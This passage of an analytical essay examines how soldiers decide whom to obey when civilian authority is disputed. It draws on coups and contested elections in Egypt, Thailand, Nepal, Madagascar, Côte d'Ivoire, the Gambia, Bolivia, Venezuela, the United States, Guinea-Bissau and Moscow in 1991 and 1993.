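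On 14 August security forces cleared two protest camps of Morsi's supporters, killing at least 817 people at the larger one, in Rabaa Square. Political violence killed more than 3,000 people in the eleven months after the coup. Sisi left the army, ran for president in May 2014 and won about 97 per cent of the vote. Egyptians did not elect a parliament until late 2015. In 2019 the government amended the constitution to give the armed forces the duty of protecting "the constitution and democracy". This is close to the role that Brazil's Supreme Court denied to Brazil's army in 2024.

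### Why an available arbiter can prevent a compromise

Politicians who think the army will step in have less reason to settle with each other, and a small calculation shows why. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that control of the government is worth 100 to each of two factions. They can divide it, say by sharing out ministries, or they can let the quarrel become a crisis, after which the army gives the whole prize to one of them. A crisis costs each faction 5, whoever wins. If each gives itself a 60 per cent chance of the army's backing, each expects this from a crisis:

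0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55

Neither faction will accept less than 55, and no split can satisfy both, because two shares of 55 come to 110, which is more than there is to divide. If each instead puts its chances at 50 per cent, each expects 45 from a crisis, and any split that gives both at least 45 is better for them.

The army can back only one side, so two estimates of 60 per cent cannot both be right. With these costs, a deal becomes impossible once the two estimates add up to more than 110 per cent. Overconfidence on both sides therefore blocks agreement, and a general encourages such overconfidence by keeping his intentions vague, as Prayut did.

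Egypt's case looks similar. In early 2013 a European Union envoy, Bernardino León, worked out a deal in which Morsi would replace his prime minister and several other ministers, and the opposition would recognise him as president and take part in parliamentary elections. Morsi never accepted it. He had appointed Sisi and seems to have trusted him almost to the end, while many of Morsi's opponents expected the army to side with the crowds.

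Thailand fits less well, because most people could tell which side the generals preferred. Suppose both factions agree that there is an 80 per cent chance the army will back the first. The first now expects 75 from a crisis and the second 15, which leaves room for a deal, but one whose terms reflect the army's sympathies rather than the voters' preferences. Yingluck made concessions by dropping the amnesty and calling an election, but Suthep refused to take part in the election.

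The calculation also treats the odds as fixed, but a faction can sometimes improve them by making the crisis worse. Raising its chance of army backing from 60 to 80 per cent is worth 20 to a faction, four times the loss from the crisis in this example. For a movement that kept losing elections, blocking the polling stations made sense as long as it expected the army to end the resulting deadlock in its favour. The politicians might not have compromised even if the army had been sure to stay out, since they could have been just as overconfident about a street fight or the next election.

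### Whether a coup can serve democracy

Some scholars think that removing a government by force can be good for democracy. The law professor Ozan Varol coined the term "democratic coup d'état" in 2012. Varol (2012), in *HILJ Symposium*, complained that legal scholars treated every coup as the work of power-hungry officers. Varol conceded that all coups have undemocratic features, but argued that some do more for democracy than others because they respond to popular opposition to an authoritarian regime, overthrow it and lead to free and fair elections. The standard example is Portugal, where junior officers ended 48 years of dictatorship in 1974. Varol (2017), in *The Democratic Coup d'État*, expanded the idea into a book after interviews in Egypt and Turkey. Roth (2012), in *HILJ Symposium*, welcomed Varol's approach of judging a change of government by its substance instead of its form.

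Neither Thai coup meets Varol's conditions, because Thaksin and Yingluck had both won free elections. Sisi's defenders could say Morsi became authoritarian when he put himself beyond the courts. But Varol also requires free and fair elections afterwards, and the government that held the 2014 vote had banned the Muslim Brotherhood and jailed its leaders.

That last condition is of little use in judging a coup while it is happening. According to a review on the law site Jotwell, any reasonably sophisticated military will say it is acting in an emergency and will step aside after elections. Both Thai junta leaders, for example, gave election timetables within about a week of taking power. Sonthi promised an election in about a year and was roughly two months late, while Prayut promised one in about fifteen months and took 58. Nobody could have told from the promises alone which of them would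 come close to keeping his.

Outside pressure can make such promises more credible. *A coup for democracy* introduces Goemans's research with Nikolay Marinov on why competitive elections have followed coups much more often since the Cold War. They attribute this to foreign donors, who began to make aid depend on elections. The pressure fails when a junta has other backers. Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states offered Egypt's new rulers $12 billion almost at once, according to an essay on the Oxford University Press (2016) blog. The essay concludes that coups more often lead to instability and repression.

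The evidence on whether coups lead to democracy is mixed. Democracy followed within two years of 14 per cent of successful coups against dictatorships between 1950 and 1989, and of 40 per cent between 1990 and 2015. But about half of the coups in the later period set up a new dictatorship. These figures exclude coups against elected governments, such as those in Thailand and Egypt.

Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) argue in *Clouds with silver linings* that mass protest separates coups with good outcomes from those with bad ones. A coup divides the elite, and if there are crowds in the streets, the new rulers may find it safer to offer reforms than to shoot. Without crowds, the rulers mostly worry about other officers and tighten control. To test this, Dahl and Gleditsch tracked every country from 1950 to 2019 on a scale from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy) and recorded where peaceful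 movements of more than 1,000 people were demanding a change of regime.

Among countries that were not democracies, a successful coup without such a movement was associated with a fall of about one point in the year it happened, and a movement without a coup with a rise of about 1.1 points. When the two coincided, the estimates add up to a rise of about 1.7 points, so a coup seemed to help a protest movement.

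Adding democracies to the sample removes almost all of that benefit. A protest movement alone is still associated with a rise of about 1.1 points, but with a successful coup as well, the combined estimate is little more than 0.1. The extra effect of combining the two is estimated too imprecisely in this sample to distinguish from zero. Protests and coups also often have the same causes, so the coups may not be responsible for the smaller gain. Still, the results suggest that crowds are a poor guide to whether soldiers should remove an elected government. In Bangkok and Cairo, a second crowd, often just as determined, supported the government.

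### Nepal and Madagascar, 2025

Young protesters brought down the governments of Nepal and Madagascar within five weeks of each other in 2025, and soldiers in both countries helped decide who would govern next. Nepal's army brokered a civilian government, while in Madagascar a colonel took the presidency.

Nepal's protests over corruption and a social media ban turned deadly on 8 September, when police fired on the crowd. Human Rights Watch's *Nepal* (2025) reports that one Kathmandu morgue received 47 bodies in two days and attributed 35 of the deaths to high-velocity gunshot wounds. On 9 September rioters burned major state buildings. eKantipur's *Everyone's question* (2025) reports that the army chief, Ashok Raj Sigdel, told the prime minister, K.P. Sharma Oli, that it would be appropriate to resign. Oli resigned that afternoon.

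Sigdel met protesters' representatives late that night. One of them recalled in The Kathmandu Post's *How Nepali Army stabilised situation and ushered in a new prime minister* (2025) that they had mainly wanted law and order restored, while the army was already focused on forming a government. The name of Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, came up in talks at army headquarters the next day, and protesters then endorsed her in a vote on the chat platform Discord. Sigdel also suggested including the former king as a party to the talks, but the king refused to come without a written invitation from the main political parties.

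President Ram Chandra Paudel spent two days trying to keep parliament from being dissolved. Dahal and Neupane (2026), in *Five days, five questions*, recount that he flew with Sigdel to see Oli, who agreed that Karki could govern if parliament stayed. On 12 September security officials told Paudel that the situation no longer allowed parliament to stay. He appointed Karki that evening, and parliament was then dissolved. Nepal voted less than six months later, on 5 March 2026. Balendra Shah, who as mayor of Kathmandu had urged the protesters to negotiate with the army chief, became prime minister.

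Nepal's constitution requires a recommendation from the National Security Council, a cabinet decision and the president's authorisation before the army can deploy. The army and the government both said that no such decision had been made on 8 or 9 September, yet soldiers were on the streets by about ten o'clock on the second night. Dahal and Neupane point out that a quick election does not make the deployment lawful. The election shows, however, that the army gave up its role as broker when it could have kept it.

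Protests over power cuts and water shortages began in Madagascar on 25 September. At least 22 people died, according to United Nations figures in ConstitutionNet's *Rebuilding and constitutional transition in Madagascar*. On 11 October an elite army unit, CAPSAT, joined the protesters. The next day it claimed command of the armed forces and named a new chief of staff. President Andry Rajoelina fled. CAPSAT's 2009 mutiny had helped put him in power.

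On 14 October, Rajoelina issued a decree from an undisclosed location to dissolve the National Assembly. Opposition politicians called the decree invalid because he had not first consulted the Assembly's president. The Assembly impeached Rajoelina with 130 votes in favour and one blank. A soldier trying to follow the law that day would have had to decide whether the decree had legally dissolved the Assembly before the impeachment vote.

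CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, made the question irrelevant by announcing right after the vote that the military was taking power. International IDEA's *Madagascar* (2025) records that he suspended the constitution and the High Constitutional Court, though the court soon resumed work. The court had meanwhile declared the presidency vacant and in effect invited him to fill it. According to the BTI Project, this gave the takeover "a semblance of legality". He took the oath on 17 October.

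Crowds cheered the coup in Madagascar, as they had in Cairo. ADF Magazine's *Madagascar Faces Uncertain Future Under Military Rule* (2026) quotes Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell, who warn that officers stage many such coups "not to advance revolutionary demands but to contain them". The African Union suspended Madagascar at once, but the regional body for southern Africa did not, which the Institute for Security Studies' *The Madagascar upheaval* calls a gamble. Randrianirina had promised elections within two years, but in November 2026 allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026) reported that the national consultation meant to come before them was running late and that the country still had no official election date.

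The two countries probably diverged partly because Nepal still had a president whom the army, the parties and the protesters all accepted as the person who could appoint a government. Sigdel could push for an outcome, but he needed Paudel's signature. By the time Randrianirina acted, Madagascar's president had fled and the Senate had just lost its own president, who would have been next in line, so an officer willing to hand over power had no obvious civilian to give it to. Randrianirina's own unit had done much to create that vacancy.

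## Disputed elections and rival presidents

After a disputed election, soldiers may find two civilians claiming their obedience, whereas in Madagascar, after the president fled, they could not easily find one. Soldiers learn who their next commander will be from an official body that announces the result. This works as long as there is only one such body and the loser accepts its decision. If two bodies announce different winners, both candidates can take the oath of office, and each can then appoint a defence minister and an army chief. Each will probably want troops within days, for instance to guard the state television station or to clear the other's supporters off the streets.

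### Two winners in Côte d'Ivoire, 2010

Côte d'Ivoire held a presidential run-off on 28 November 2010, after five years of delays. A failed coup in 2002 had split the country. President Laurent Gbagbo kept the south and the regular army, while rebels called the Forces nouvelles held the north. Gbagbo's opponent in the run-off, former prime minister Alassane Ouattara, had his strongest support in the north. In a televised debate three days before the vote, both men promised to accept the result.

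The Independent Electoral Commission was to announce provisional results, and the Constitutional Council would then proclaim the final ones. On 30 November, commissioners from Gbagbo's camp physically stopped the commission's spokesman from reading out the first figures, as the United Nations' *Twenty-seventh progress report of the Secretary-General* (2011) describes. On 2 December, the commission's chair announced that Ouattara had won, speaking from an Abidjan hotel guarded by UN troops. That evening the Council's president, Paul Yao N'Dré, declared the announcement void because the commission had missed a three-day deadline. The next day he cancelled the votes of seven northern departments, citing violence and missing signatures on tally sheets, and proclaimed Gbagbo the winner.

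| | Electoral commission, 2 December | Constitutional Council, 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Ouattara | 2,483,164 votes (54.10%) | 1,938,672 votes (48.55%) |
| Gbagbo | 2,107,055 votes (45.90%) | 2,054,537 votes (51.45%) |
| Turnout | 81% | 71% |

The Council had removed about 597,000 votes, 91 per cent of them Ouattara's.

The United Nations also had a formal role in the election, because Ivorian leaders had asked it in a 2005 peace agreement to certify the result. Y.J. Choi, the head of its mission, did so and publicly explained his three methods (Choi 2010). On election night, 721 of his staff telephoned in the results from a selection of polling stations. Others collected totals from 19 regional commissions, and 120 people worked in shifts to check some 20,000 tally sheets for signs of fraud. All three methods gave similar percentages. Choi then tested Gbagbo's complaint by excluding every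 tally sheet from the disputed departments that lacked the signature of a Gbagbo representative, and Ouattara still won comfortably.

The Council's ruling also looks legally wrong. The electoral code let the Council annul the whole election if irregularities had changed the outcome, but not throw out the results from some departments and name a winner from the rest. The Carter Center's *International Election Observation Mission to Côte d'Ivoire* makes this point and adds that the Council decided far too fast to have examined the evidence properly. The president of the republic appointed the Council's president and three of its six other members, and the president of the National Assembly appointed the remaining three. The Council's president, Yao N'Dré, had been Gbagbo's interior minister.

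But nobody in Côte d'Ivoire had the authority to correct the Constitutional Council, because Article 98 of the constitution allowed no appeal against its decisions and made them binding on "all administrative, judicial and military authorities". At Gbagbo's request, the Council relied on that article in *Opinion No. CI-2010-A-035/22-12/CC/SG of 22 December 2010* (2010) to declare Ouattara's oath, and everything he had done as president, null and void. Piccolino (2014) reports that Gbagbo's supporters held the Council's figures to be the only valid ones.

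When Choi (2010) certified Ouattara as the winner, he argued in *Statement on the Certification of the Result of the Second Round* that the UN did not have to respect the Council's verdict in all circumstances, because the Ivorian government had accepted his role as certifier. This explains why the UN was free to disagree, but it is less help to an Ivorian soldier deciding whom to obey, since the constitution did not place a UN envoy above the Council. Africa Portal's *Lessons for UN Electoral Certification from the 2010 Disputed Presidential Poll* later recommended writing any future certification role into the law governing the election.

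The court with final authority over the election was therefore part of the dispute. An army that obeyed whoever the constitutional court named would have backed the man who lost the vote. To obey the real winner instead, it would have had to overrule the court, and generals who stage coups often claim to know better than the courts too.

### How Côte d'Ivoire's army chose

The armed forces chief, General Philippe Mangou, pledged the military's allegiance to Gbagbo on state television, VOA News reported. Gbagbo took the oath before the Council on 4 December. Ouattara said he could not reach the Council safely and took his oath by letter. He governed from the hotel with a cabinet of 13, while Gbagbo had 33 ministers and controlled the ministries.

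Within a week, the West African regional bloc ECOWAS, the UN Security Council and the African Union had all backed Ouattara. The finance ministers who oversee the regional currency gave only his representatives access to the state's accounts. A month later, Gbagbo's forces broke into the regional central bank's Ivorian branches and reportedly took $400 million. When Ouattara's supporters tried to march on the state broadcaster on 16 December, Gbagbo's forces killed at least 50 people. In March they fired mortars into Abobo, a pro-Ouattara part of Abidjan, and killed more than 25 people in one day.

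Because the army would not obey him, Ouattara signed a decree on 17 March 2011 merging the regular forces and the northern rebels into the Republican Forces of Côte d'Ivoire. In practice, this made the rebels his national army. They launched a general offensive on 28 March and were soon close to Abidjan. Mangou took refuge with the South African ambassador on 30 March, and the head of the military police reportedly went over to Ouattara the next day, according to Security Council Report's *Côte d'Ivoire*. Four days after fleeing, Mangou came out and met Gbagbo again.

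UN and French forces, which had a mandate to protect civilians from heavy weapons, attacked Gbagbo's strongholds in the city. Ouattara's fighters captured him on 11 April. The next day five generals swore loyalty to Ouattara one by one, as NewsOne's *Ivory Coast generals pledge loyalty to president* reports, and Mangou ordered soldiers back to work under the new president.

Mangou later defended his conduct when he testified at Gbagbo's trial before the International Criminal Court, which ended in acquittal. He said that it was not the military's place to announce election results and that the army was guided by the country's institutions, according to International Justice Monitor's *Philippe Mangou at the ICC*. He regarded Gbagbo as president until 11 March, the day after African heads of state confirmed their recognition of Ouattara. But he did not leave his post until 30 March, when Ouattara's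 troops were approaching, so fear of defeat explains the timing better than respect for institutions.

On 4 May the Council, still under Yao N'Dré, also reversed itself and proclaimed Ouattara president. According to Doumbia (2013), in *Le Conseil constitutionnel ivoirien, un juge électoral entre contraintes politiques*, the new decision retroactively validated acts that Ouattara had performed before he was invested as president. The Council had declared those acts void in December. It was ruling on the same votes, but control of Abidjan had changed since then. An officer who followed the Council's rulings throughout would have fought for Gbagbo for months and then learned that some of the orders he had refused were valid.

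At least 3,000 people died. Ouattara had the better claim to the presidency, but Human Rights Watch (2011) found that forces on both sides had committed war crimes. The Red Cross estimated that about 800 people died in the western town of Duékoué, which Ouattara's forces had captured.

### The Gambia's army chief changes sides, 2017

Yahya Jammeh had ruled the Gambia since a coup in 1994. He lost the election of 1 December 2016 to Adama Barrow, conceded, and then rejected the result a week later. The Supreme Court had too few judges to hear his challenge. Barrow's team said that the army chief, General Ousman Badjie, supported them. But on 4 January 2017 Badjie assured Jammeh of the armed forces' "unflinching loyalty and support", as DW's *Gambia army chief backs controversial president* (2017) reports.

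Barrow took the oath on 19 January at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, and ECOWAS sent troops across the border to install him. ECOWAS said its force numbered 7,000, while Gulf Times' *Gambia army chief abandons Jammeh* gives estimates of 800 to 2,500 for the Gambian army. Badjie said that his men would not fight and would welcome the foreign troops with a cup of tea, according to Africanews' *The Gambia president Barrow retains Jammeh's peace loving army chief* (2017). That evening he danced in the streets with Barrow's supporters. Jammeh left the country two days later, without a battle.

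Badjie could have defended both positions in law. On 4 January Jammeh was still president whoever had won the election, because his term had two weeks to run. By the evening of the 19th, Jammeh's only claim to office was a 90-day extension parliament had just granted. But by then Badjie also faced a much larger army, and his public statements do not show whether the law or the opposing force moved him. Both claimants had at some point believed they had his support, so neither could have safely relied on his word. Barrow first kept him in his post, then dismissed him and ten other senior officers at the end of February.

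### A general's suggestion in Bolivia, 2019

President Evo Morales of Bolivia ran for a fourth term in October 2019. Voters had refused to lift presidential term limits in a 2016 referendum, but the constitutional court had set them aside. Morales needed a ten-point lead to avoid a run-off. Election officials stopped updating the preliminary count while his lead was below that, and when they resumed a day later, it was just above ten points. Protests spread, and on 8 November police units began to mutiny. The armed forces announced the next day that they would never confront the people.

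On the morning of 10 November 2019, auditors from the Organization of American States reported that they had found manipulation in Bolivia's presidential election, and President Evo Morales agreed to hold a new one. That afternoon the commander of the armed forces, General Williams Kaliman, publicly suggested that Morales resign so that peace could return. Morales resigned shortly afterwards and left for Mexico, and the officials next in line resigned too. On 12 November Jeanine Áñez, an opposition senator and the Senate's second vice-president, declared herself president in a session without a quorum, and the constitutional court endorsed her.

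Bolivians still argue over whether this was a coup. Those who say it was not point out that no officer took power and that the main trade union federation had also urged Morales to consider resigning. Kaliman could also cite a statute that lets the high command analyse internal conflicts and suggest solutions to the appropriate authorities. Those who call it a coup reply that Morales had already conceded a new election, and that a president whose police have mutinied cannot freely refuse the army's advice. Their argument is stronger on the question of pressure, because a general, unlike a trade union leader, commands troops whom the president needs to stay in office.

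Kaliman also spoke before anyone had settled whether the election was fraudulent. The political scientists Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez later found that the late shift towards Morales, an important part of the auditors' case, could have arisen without fraud. They did not examine the auditors' other evidence, such as irregular tally sheets and hidden computer servers. Under Áñez, soldiers and police put down protests by Morales's supporters, and about 20 people died in two incidents that November. Morales's party won the rerun in October 2020 with 55 per cent of the vote.

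### Recognition without command in Venezuela, 2019

President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela began a second term on 10 January 2019, after an election from which the authorities had barred his leading opponents. The opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, argued that the election was void and the presidency therefore vacant, and that Article 233 of the constitution passed the office to the Assembly's president until a new vote. Juan Guaidó, who held that post, took an oath as acting president before a crowd in Caracas on 23 January. The United States recognised him the same day, and more than 50 countries eventually followed. On 24 January the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, appeared with other commanders to declare the armed forces' loyalty to Maduro.

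Guaidó promised an amnesty to soldiers who changed sides. Hundreds crossed into Colombia, but hardly any of them held important commands. On 30 April he stood outside an air base in Caracas with a few dozen soldiers and called on the rest of the armed forces to join him. The head of the intelligence service broke with Maduro, but no large unit did, and the uprising ended within about a day.

Foreign recognition gave Guaidó control of some property abroad. His appointees took over Citgo, a large US oil refiner owned by the Venezuelan state. In a dispute over about $1.9 billion of Venezuelan gold in the Bank of England, the UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that British courts had to treat him as president because the British government did. Inside Venezuela, he could not command even the police. The opposition itself voted to end his interim government in December 2022, and Maduro remained in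 power until US forces seized him in January 2026.

Ouattara had been in a similar position in December 2010, with wide recognition but only a hotel to govern from. However, he also had the support of the northern rebels and, later, of French and UN forces. Foreign judges and bankers have to follow their own government's view of who is president, but a soldier's commanders are much closer to him than any foreign government and can punish him for acting on its view.

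### American attempts to stay out, 1876 and 2021

In the United States presidential election of 1876, the Democrat, Samuel Tilden, had 184 undisputed electoral votes, one short of a majority. The Republican, Rutherford Hayes, had 165. The other 20 were in dispute. In Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina, each party sent Congress its own list of electors, and in Oregon the parties disputed a single elector. Federal troops had been in the South since the Civil War. President Ulysses Grant instructed General William Sherman to have the commanders in Louisiana and Florida keep the peace, protect the boards that were counting the votes, and report fraud by either side.

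The constitution did not make clear who should choose between rival certificates, so Congress created a commission of five senators, five representatives and five Supreme Court justices. The commission gave every disputed vote to Hayes, by eight to seven along party lines. Congress declared him elected on 2 March 1877, two days before Grant's term ended. Tilden's supporters thought the decision was partisan, much as Ouattara's supporters would view the ruling against him in 2010. Tilden and most Democrats in Congress still accepted the commission's decision. Grant remained the undisputed president throughout, so no officer had to decide who was commander in chief.

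Soldiers did affect two disputes over governorships. In Louisiana and South Carolina, a Republican and a Democrat each claimed to have won, and federal troops at the statehouses kept the Republicans in office. When Hayes ordered those troops back to barracks in April 1877, the Democrats took over within days, an early sign that withdrawing soldiers can favour one side as much as using them. The following year Congress passed the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army to enforce the law and which limited President Trump in 2025.

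In December 2020 Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser, suggested that Trump could use the military to rerun the election in states he had lost. All ten living former defence secretaries replied in *The Washington Post* on 3 January 2021. They wrote that involving the armed forces in an election dispute would be dangerous, unlawful and unconstitutional, and warned that officials who took part could face criminal penalties. Three days later a crowd stormed the Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes. On 12 January the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, condemned the attack in a memorandum to everyone in the armed forces. Their chairman, General Mark Milley, also worried that month about nuclear orders.

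Both groups wanted to keep the army out of the dispute, yet both made clear who had won. The former secretaries wrote that the time for questioning the results had passed. The Joint Chiefs wrote that Joe Biden would become commander in chief on 20 January, citing confirmation of the result by the states and the courts and its certification by Congress. The chiefs did not have to judge the election themselves, because every institution with a legal role in deciding it had reached the same conclusion.

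In seven states that Biden had won, groups of Trump's supporters had signed certificates presenting themselves as the state's electors. No governor, legislature or court endorsed these certificates, whereas in 1876 a governor or another state official had signed some of the rival lists. If a single state government had backed Trump's electors, the Joint Chiefs could not have written that sentence so easily. In 2022 Congress made this kind of dispute less likely by requiring itself to treat the certificate from a state's governor as conclusive, unless a court orders a change.

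### Guinea-Bissau, November 2025

Officers in Guinea-Bissau took power before the official election results were published. The country voted on 23 November 2025, and both President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his main challenger, Fernando Dias, claimed to have won. The electoral commission was due to publish the results on 27 November. On 26 November, officers announced on television that they had taken control and suspended the election, saying they had discovered a plot to manipulate it. General Horta N'Tam took an oath the next day as head of a one-year transition.

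Embaló had phoned journalists to report his own overthrow, and he soon left the country unharmed. Dias accused him of staging the coup to avoid defeat. Goodluck Jonathan, a former Nigerian president who was there to observe the vote, also doubted the coup was real. N'Tam was known to be close to Embaló, which fits the accusation, but nobody has proved it.

In early December, Guinea-Bissau's electoral commission announced that it could not complete the count because armed men had taken tally sheets and destroyed the server that held the results. In Côte d'Ivoire, Choi could check the Constitutional Council's ruling because his staff had their own copies of the tally sheets. Without a complete set in Guinea-Bissau, neither Embaló nor Dias could obtain an official result, and the officers never had to choose between two certified presidents.

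## Two centres of command in Moscow in 1991 and 1993

Soldiers in Moscow received incompatible orders from rival leaders twice in little more than two years. Both crises centred on the White House, where the Russian republic's parliament met. In August 1991 Boris Yeltsin defied a coup from inside the building, and the army did not attack. In October 1993 the army shelled it on Yeltsin's orders while his opponents were inside. Many of the same officers took part both times, which makes the two crises easier to compare than events in different countries.

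### Who could command the Soviet army in August 1991

The Soviet Union was a federation of 15 republics. The Centre for European Reform points out that the Soviet parliament had chosen Mikhail Gorbachev as Soviet president, whereas Yeltsin had won the presidency of Russia, the largest republic, by popular vote in June 1991. A new treaty, due for signature on 20 August, would have moved much of the central government's power to the republics.

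Senior officers feared that this would break up the army. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (Brusstar and Jones, 1995) describes how republics had begun to keep conscripts at home or stop the draft altogether. In Georgia, compliance with the draft fell from 94 per cent in spring 1989 to 11 per cent in autumn 1990. The defence minister, Marshal Dmitrii Yazov, warned publicly that national armies would destroy the country's ability to defend itself.

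On 18 August a group of officials visited Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and pressed him to accept a state of emergency. He refused, and they left him there under guard. The next morning an eight-man emergency committee announced that he was ill and that the vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, had taken over. The committee included the prime minister, the interior minister, Yazov, and the head of the KGB security service, Vladimir Kryuchkov.

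The constitution let the vice-president replace a president who could not do the job, so Yanaev's claim would have been sound if Gorbachev had been ill. He was not ill, but a tank commander could not check that. Some politicians thought that both sides were breaking the law. Vladimir Isakov, who chaired one chamber of Russia's parliament, believed that the treaty would override the Soviet constitution and much of the Russian one without a vote in parliament. In his diary, published as *ГКЧП начинает и... проигрывает* ("The emergency committee begins and... loses"), he says he told colleagues that the committee had staged a coup in answer to another coup planned for the following day.

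Yeltsin made his own claim to command on 19 August with a decree, translated as *Eltsin Voids the Acts of the Putsch* (1991). It placed the Soviet defence ministry, interior ministry and KGB under his authority on Russian territory, and dismissed any official who carried out the committee's orders. RFE/RL's *Daily Report No. 158* (1991) records that in a second decree the next day, Yeltsin took command of all armed forces in Russia, ordered them back to their bases and declared Yazov's orders invalid. He then made General Konstantin Kobets Russia's defence minister.

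Soviet law did not let the president of a republic command the Soviet army. Yeltsin argued that the plotters had left the forces without constitutional oversight, and that he was providing it until the plotters were gone. Gorbachev, the only person with an undisputed right to command, was in Crimea without a working telephone, and he soon lost his nuclear briefcase too.

### Orders that reached every unit but set no task

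The committee could send orders through the army's regular channels. According to Foye (1991), in *Leading Plotters in the Armed Forces*, Yazov sent a coded directive at 4:30 a.m. on 19 August, cancelling leave, putting troops on alert and ordering them to work with the KGB and "healthy forces" in local government. At six he told his senior commanders that Yanaev was acting president. Any officer who checked the source of these orders would have found them genuine.

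The air force chief, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, told a parliamentary inquiry in February 1992 that Yazov had wanted no bloodshed, and that neither that meeting nor the directive had mentioned using weapons against civilians (*Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup*, 1996). The army nevertheless sent about 5,000 soldiers, more than 350 tanks and 270 armoured vehicles into Moscow.

Kobets, who led the official review of the army's conduct, told the same hearing that nobody knew what the alert was for. Under standing plans, commanders who received the signal had to act on it or face a court martial. The signal also reached nuclear missile submarines in the Arctic, which could have no part in a struggle over Moscow. Almost every commander complied, but the troops sat in the streets without a clear task while crowds gathered around them.

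This delay mattered a good deal. Isakov drove round the White House before ten on the first morning, saw one or two policemen at each entrance, and thought there could be no better time to storm it. By the following night, thousands of people surrounded the building.

Commanders used the lack of clear instructions in different ways. In Leningrad, General Viktor Samsonov announced the state of emergency on television but then agreed with the mayor to keep his troops out of the city. In Moscow, Major Sergei Yevdokimov moved six tanks close to the White House as a token defence. The Moscow Times' *Moscow in 1991, Grozny in 1995* reports that Kobets's staff then telephoned friends in the army to say that part of the Taman division had changed sides. It also reports that the tanks had no ammunition, whereas Kobets testified that tanks had carried ammunition because the alert plans required it.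 Both accounts may be right if they refer to different units.

Around midday on 20 August, the deputy defence minister Vladislav Achalov met other officers and KGB officials to plan an attack on the White House. Pavel Grachev, the commander of the airborne troops, who had already helped to prepare the state of emergency, was among them. He later testified that he thought the attack a "dubious idea" but kept his opinion to himself. General Boris Gromov, also present, said that nobody refused the task he was given. Meanwhile, Grachev and Shaposhnikov were privately promising Yeltsin's side that they would defy an order to attack.

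That night Achalov reported on the size of the crowd, and Yazov halted the operation. Three civilians had died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. The next morning Yazov's commanders urged him to withdraw the troops. He agreed, and the coup collapsed within hours.

Sebestyen (2026) argues in *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union* that the 1991 coup was bound to fail once the army refused to fire on protesters. Brusstar and Jones give a more careful account, in which nobody ever gave the order to storm the parliament building and only a few troops went over to Yeltsin. Officers were willing to deploy but reluctant to use force, and Defence Minister Yazov knew it. Because he never gave the order, nobody knows how many would have obeyed.

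Shaposhnikov replaced Yazov and removed about thirty senior commanders. He told the inquiry that he did not blame anyone for carrying out the directive, since practically everyone had. He dismissed the officers who had done more than it required, such as by organising meetings in support of the committee or punishing subordinates who opposed it. The commander of ground forces, Valentin Varennikov, refused an amnesty and stood trial. *What Happened To The August 1991 Soviet Coup Plotters?*, from Johnson's Russia List, reports that a judge acquitted him of treason in August 1994, partly because he had followed Yazov's orders. Obeying the regular chain of command thus helped an officer in court even though Yazov, at the top of it, had joined the coup.

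### Decree 1400 and the second Russian president

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Yeltsin became the leader of an independent Russia. He still had to work with a parliament elected in 1990 and a much-amended Soviet constitution. The parliament had backed him in 1991 and given him emergency powers to reform the economy, but by 1993 it was blocking most of his proposals. His vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, and the parliament's speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov, led the opposition, though both had supported him during the coup.

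On 21 September 1993 Yeltsin issued Decree 1400, which dissolved parliament and called elections for December. The constitution gave him no such power, and it provided that a president who tried to dissolve an elected body would lose his powers at once. That night the Constitutional Court ruled, by nine votes to four, that the decree was unconstitutional and gave grounds for removing him. Parliament declared Yeltsin's powers at an end and swore in Rutskoi as president. Rutskoi appointed his own defence minister, Achalov, who had planned the attack on the parliament building two years earlier.

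Yeltsin defended his actions mainly by arguing that he had the better claim to legitimacy. In a referendum that April, about 59 per cent of voters had said they trusted him, and he was offering new elections. He also kept the Kremlin, the ministries and his own defence minister, now Grachev. President Bill Clinton telephoned at once to support him. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2023), Yeltsin assured Clinton that there would be no bloodshed.

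| | August 1991 | September–October 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Side with the regular chain of command | Emergency committee, through Yazov | Yeltsin, through Grachev |
| Main flaw in its legal claim | The president was not ill | The Constitutional Court had ruled against Yeltsin |
| Rival claimant | Yeltsin, as president of Russia | Rutskoi, sworn in by parliament |
| Rival's defence minister | Kobets | Achalov |
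| Order to storm the White House | Planned but never given | Given on 4 October |
| Winner | Yeltsin | Yeltsin |

Yeltsin wrote in his 1994 memoir that he told Grachev of his plan on 12 September, and that Grachev supported it and had long thought parliament should be closed. Yet on 22 September the defence ministry's leadership reportedly voted unanimously to stay neutral, and Grachev went along with them. Of the servicemen polled three days later, 80 per cent wanted the army to stay out.

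Few soldiers joined parliament's side. A colonel from an air defence regiment set out for the White House with 18 subordinates, and a junior officer loaded 18 conscripts into a truck. Other soldiers stopped both groups on the way.

### The night of 3 October and the written order

Neutrality became much harder to maintain on the afternoon of 3 October. Parliament's supporters broke through the police lines around the White House, took over the mayor's offices and attacked the Ostankino television centre. Grachev promised Yeltsin that troops were coming, but they stopped outside the city. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Yeltsin wrote of being angry when he found out. Grachev's explanation was that a long column of armoured vehicles moves at about 20 kilometres an hour.

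In the early hours of 4 October Yeltsin went to the defence ministry. By his account, the generals had nothing to suggest until a captain from his security staff outlined an attack with ten tanks. Grachev then asked for a written order to use tanks in Moscow.

Yeltsin and Grachev agree that Grachev asked for a written order, but accounts differ on whether he received one. Taylor (2001), in *Russia's Passive Army*, concludes that a direct, written order from Yeltsin got the army moving, and Yeltsin's memoir says that he had one drawn up. Grachev denied this in an interview years later, *The Army and the Putsch of 1993*. He said that Yeltsin angrily promised a written order, never sent it, and telephoned at about five in the morning to hint that a spoken order would have to be enough. Both men had reasons to present themselves favourably, and Grachev mistakenly dated the meeting a day early.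 No Russian archival documents on the crisis were available as of 2023.

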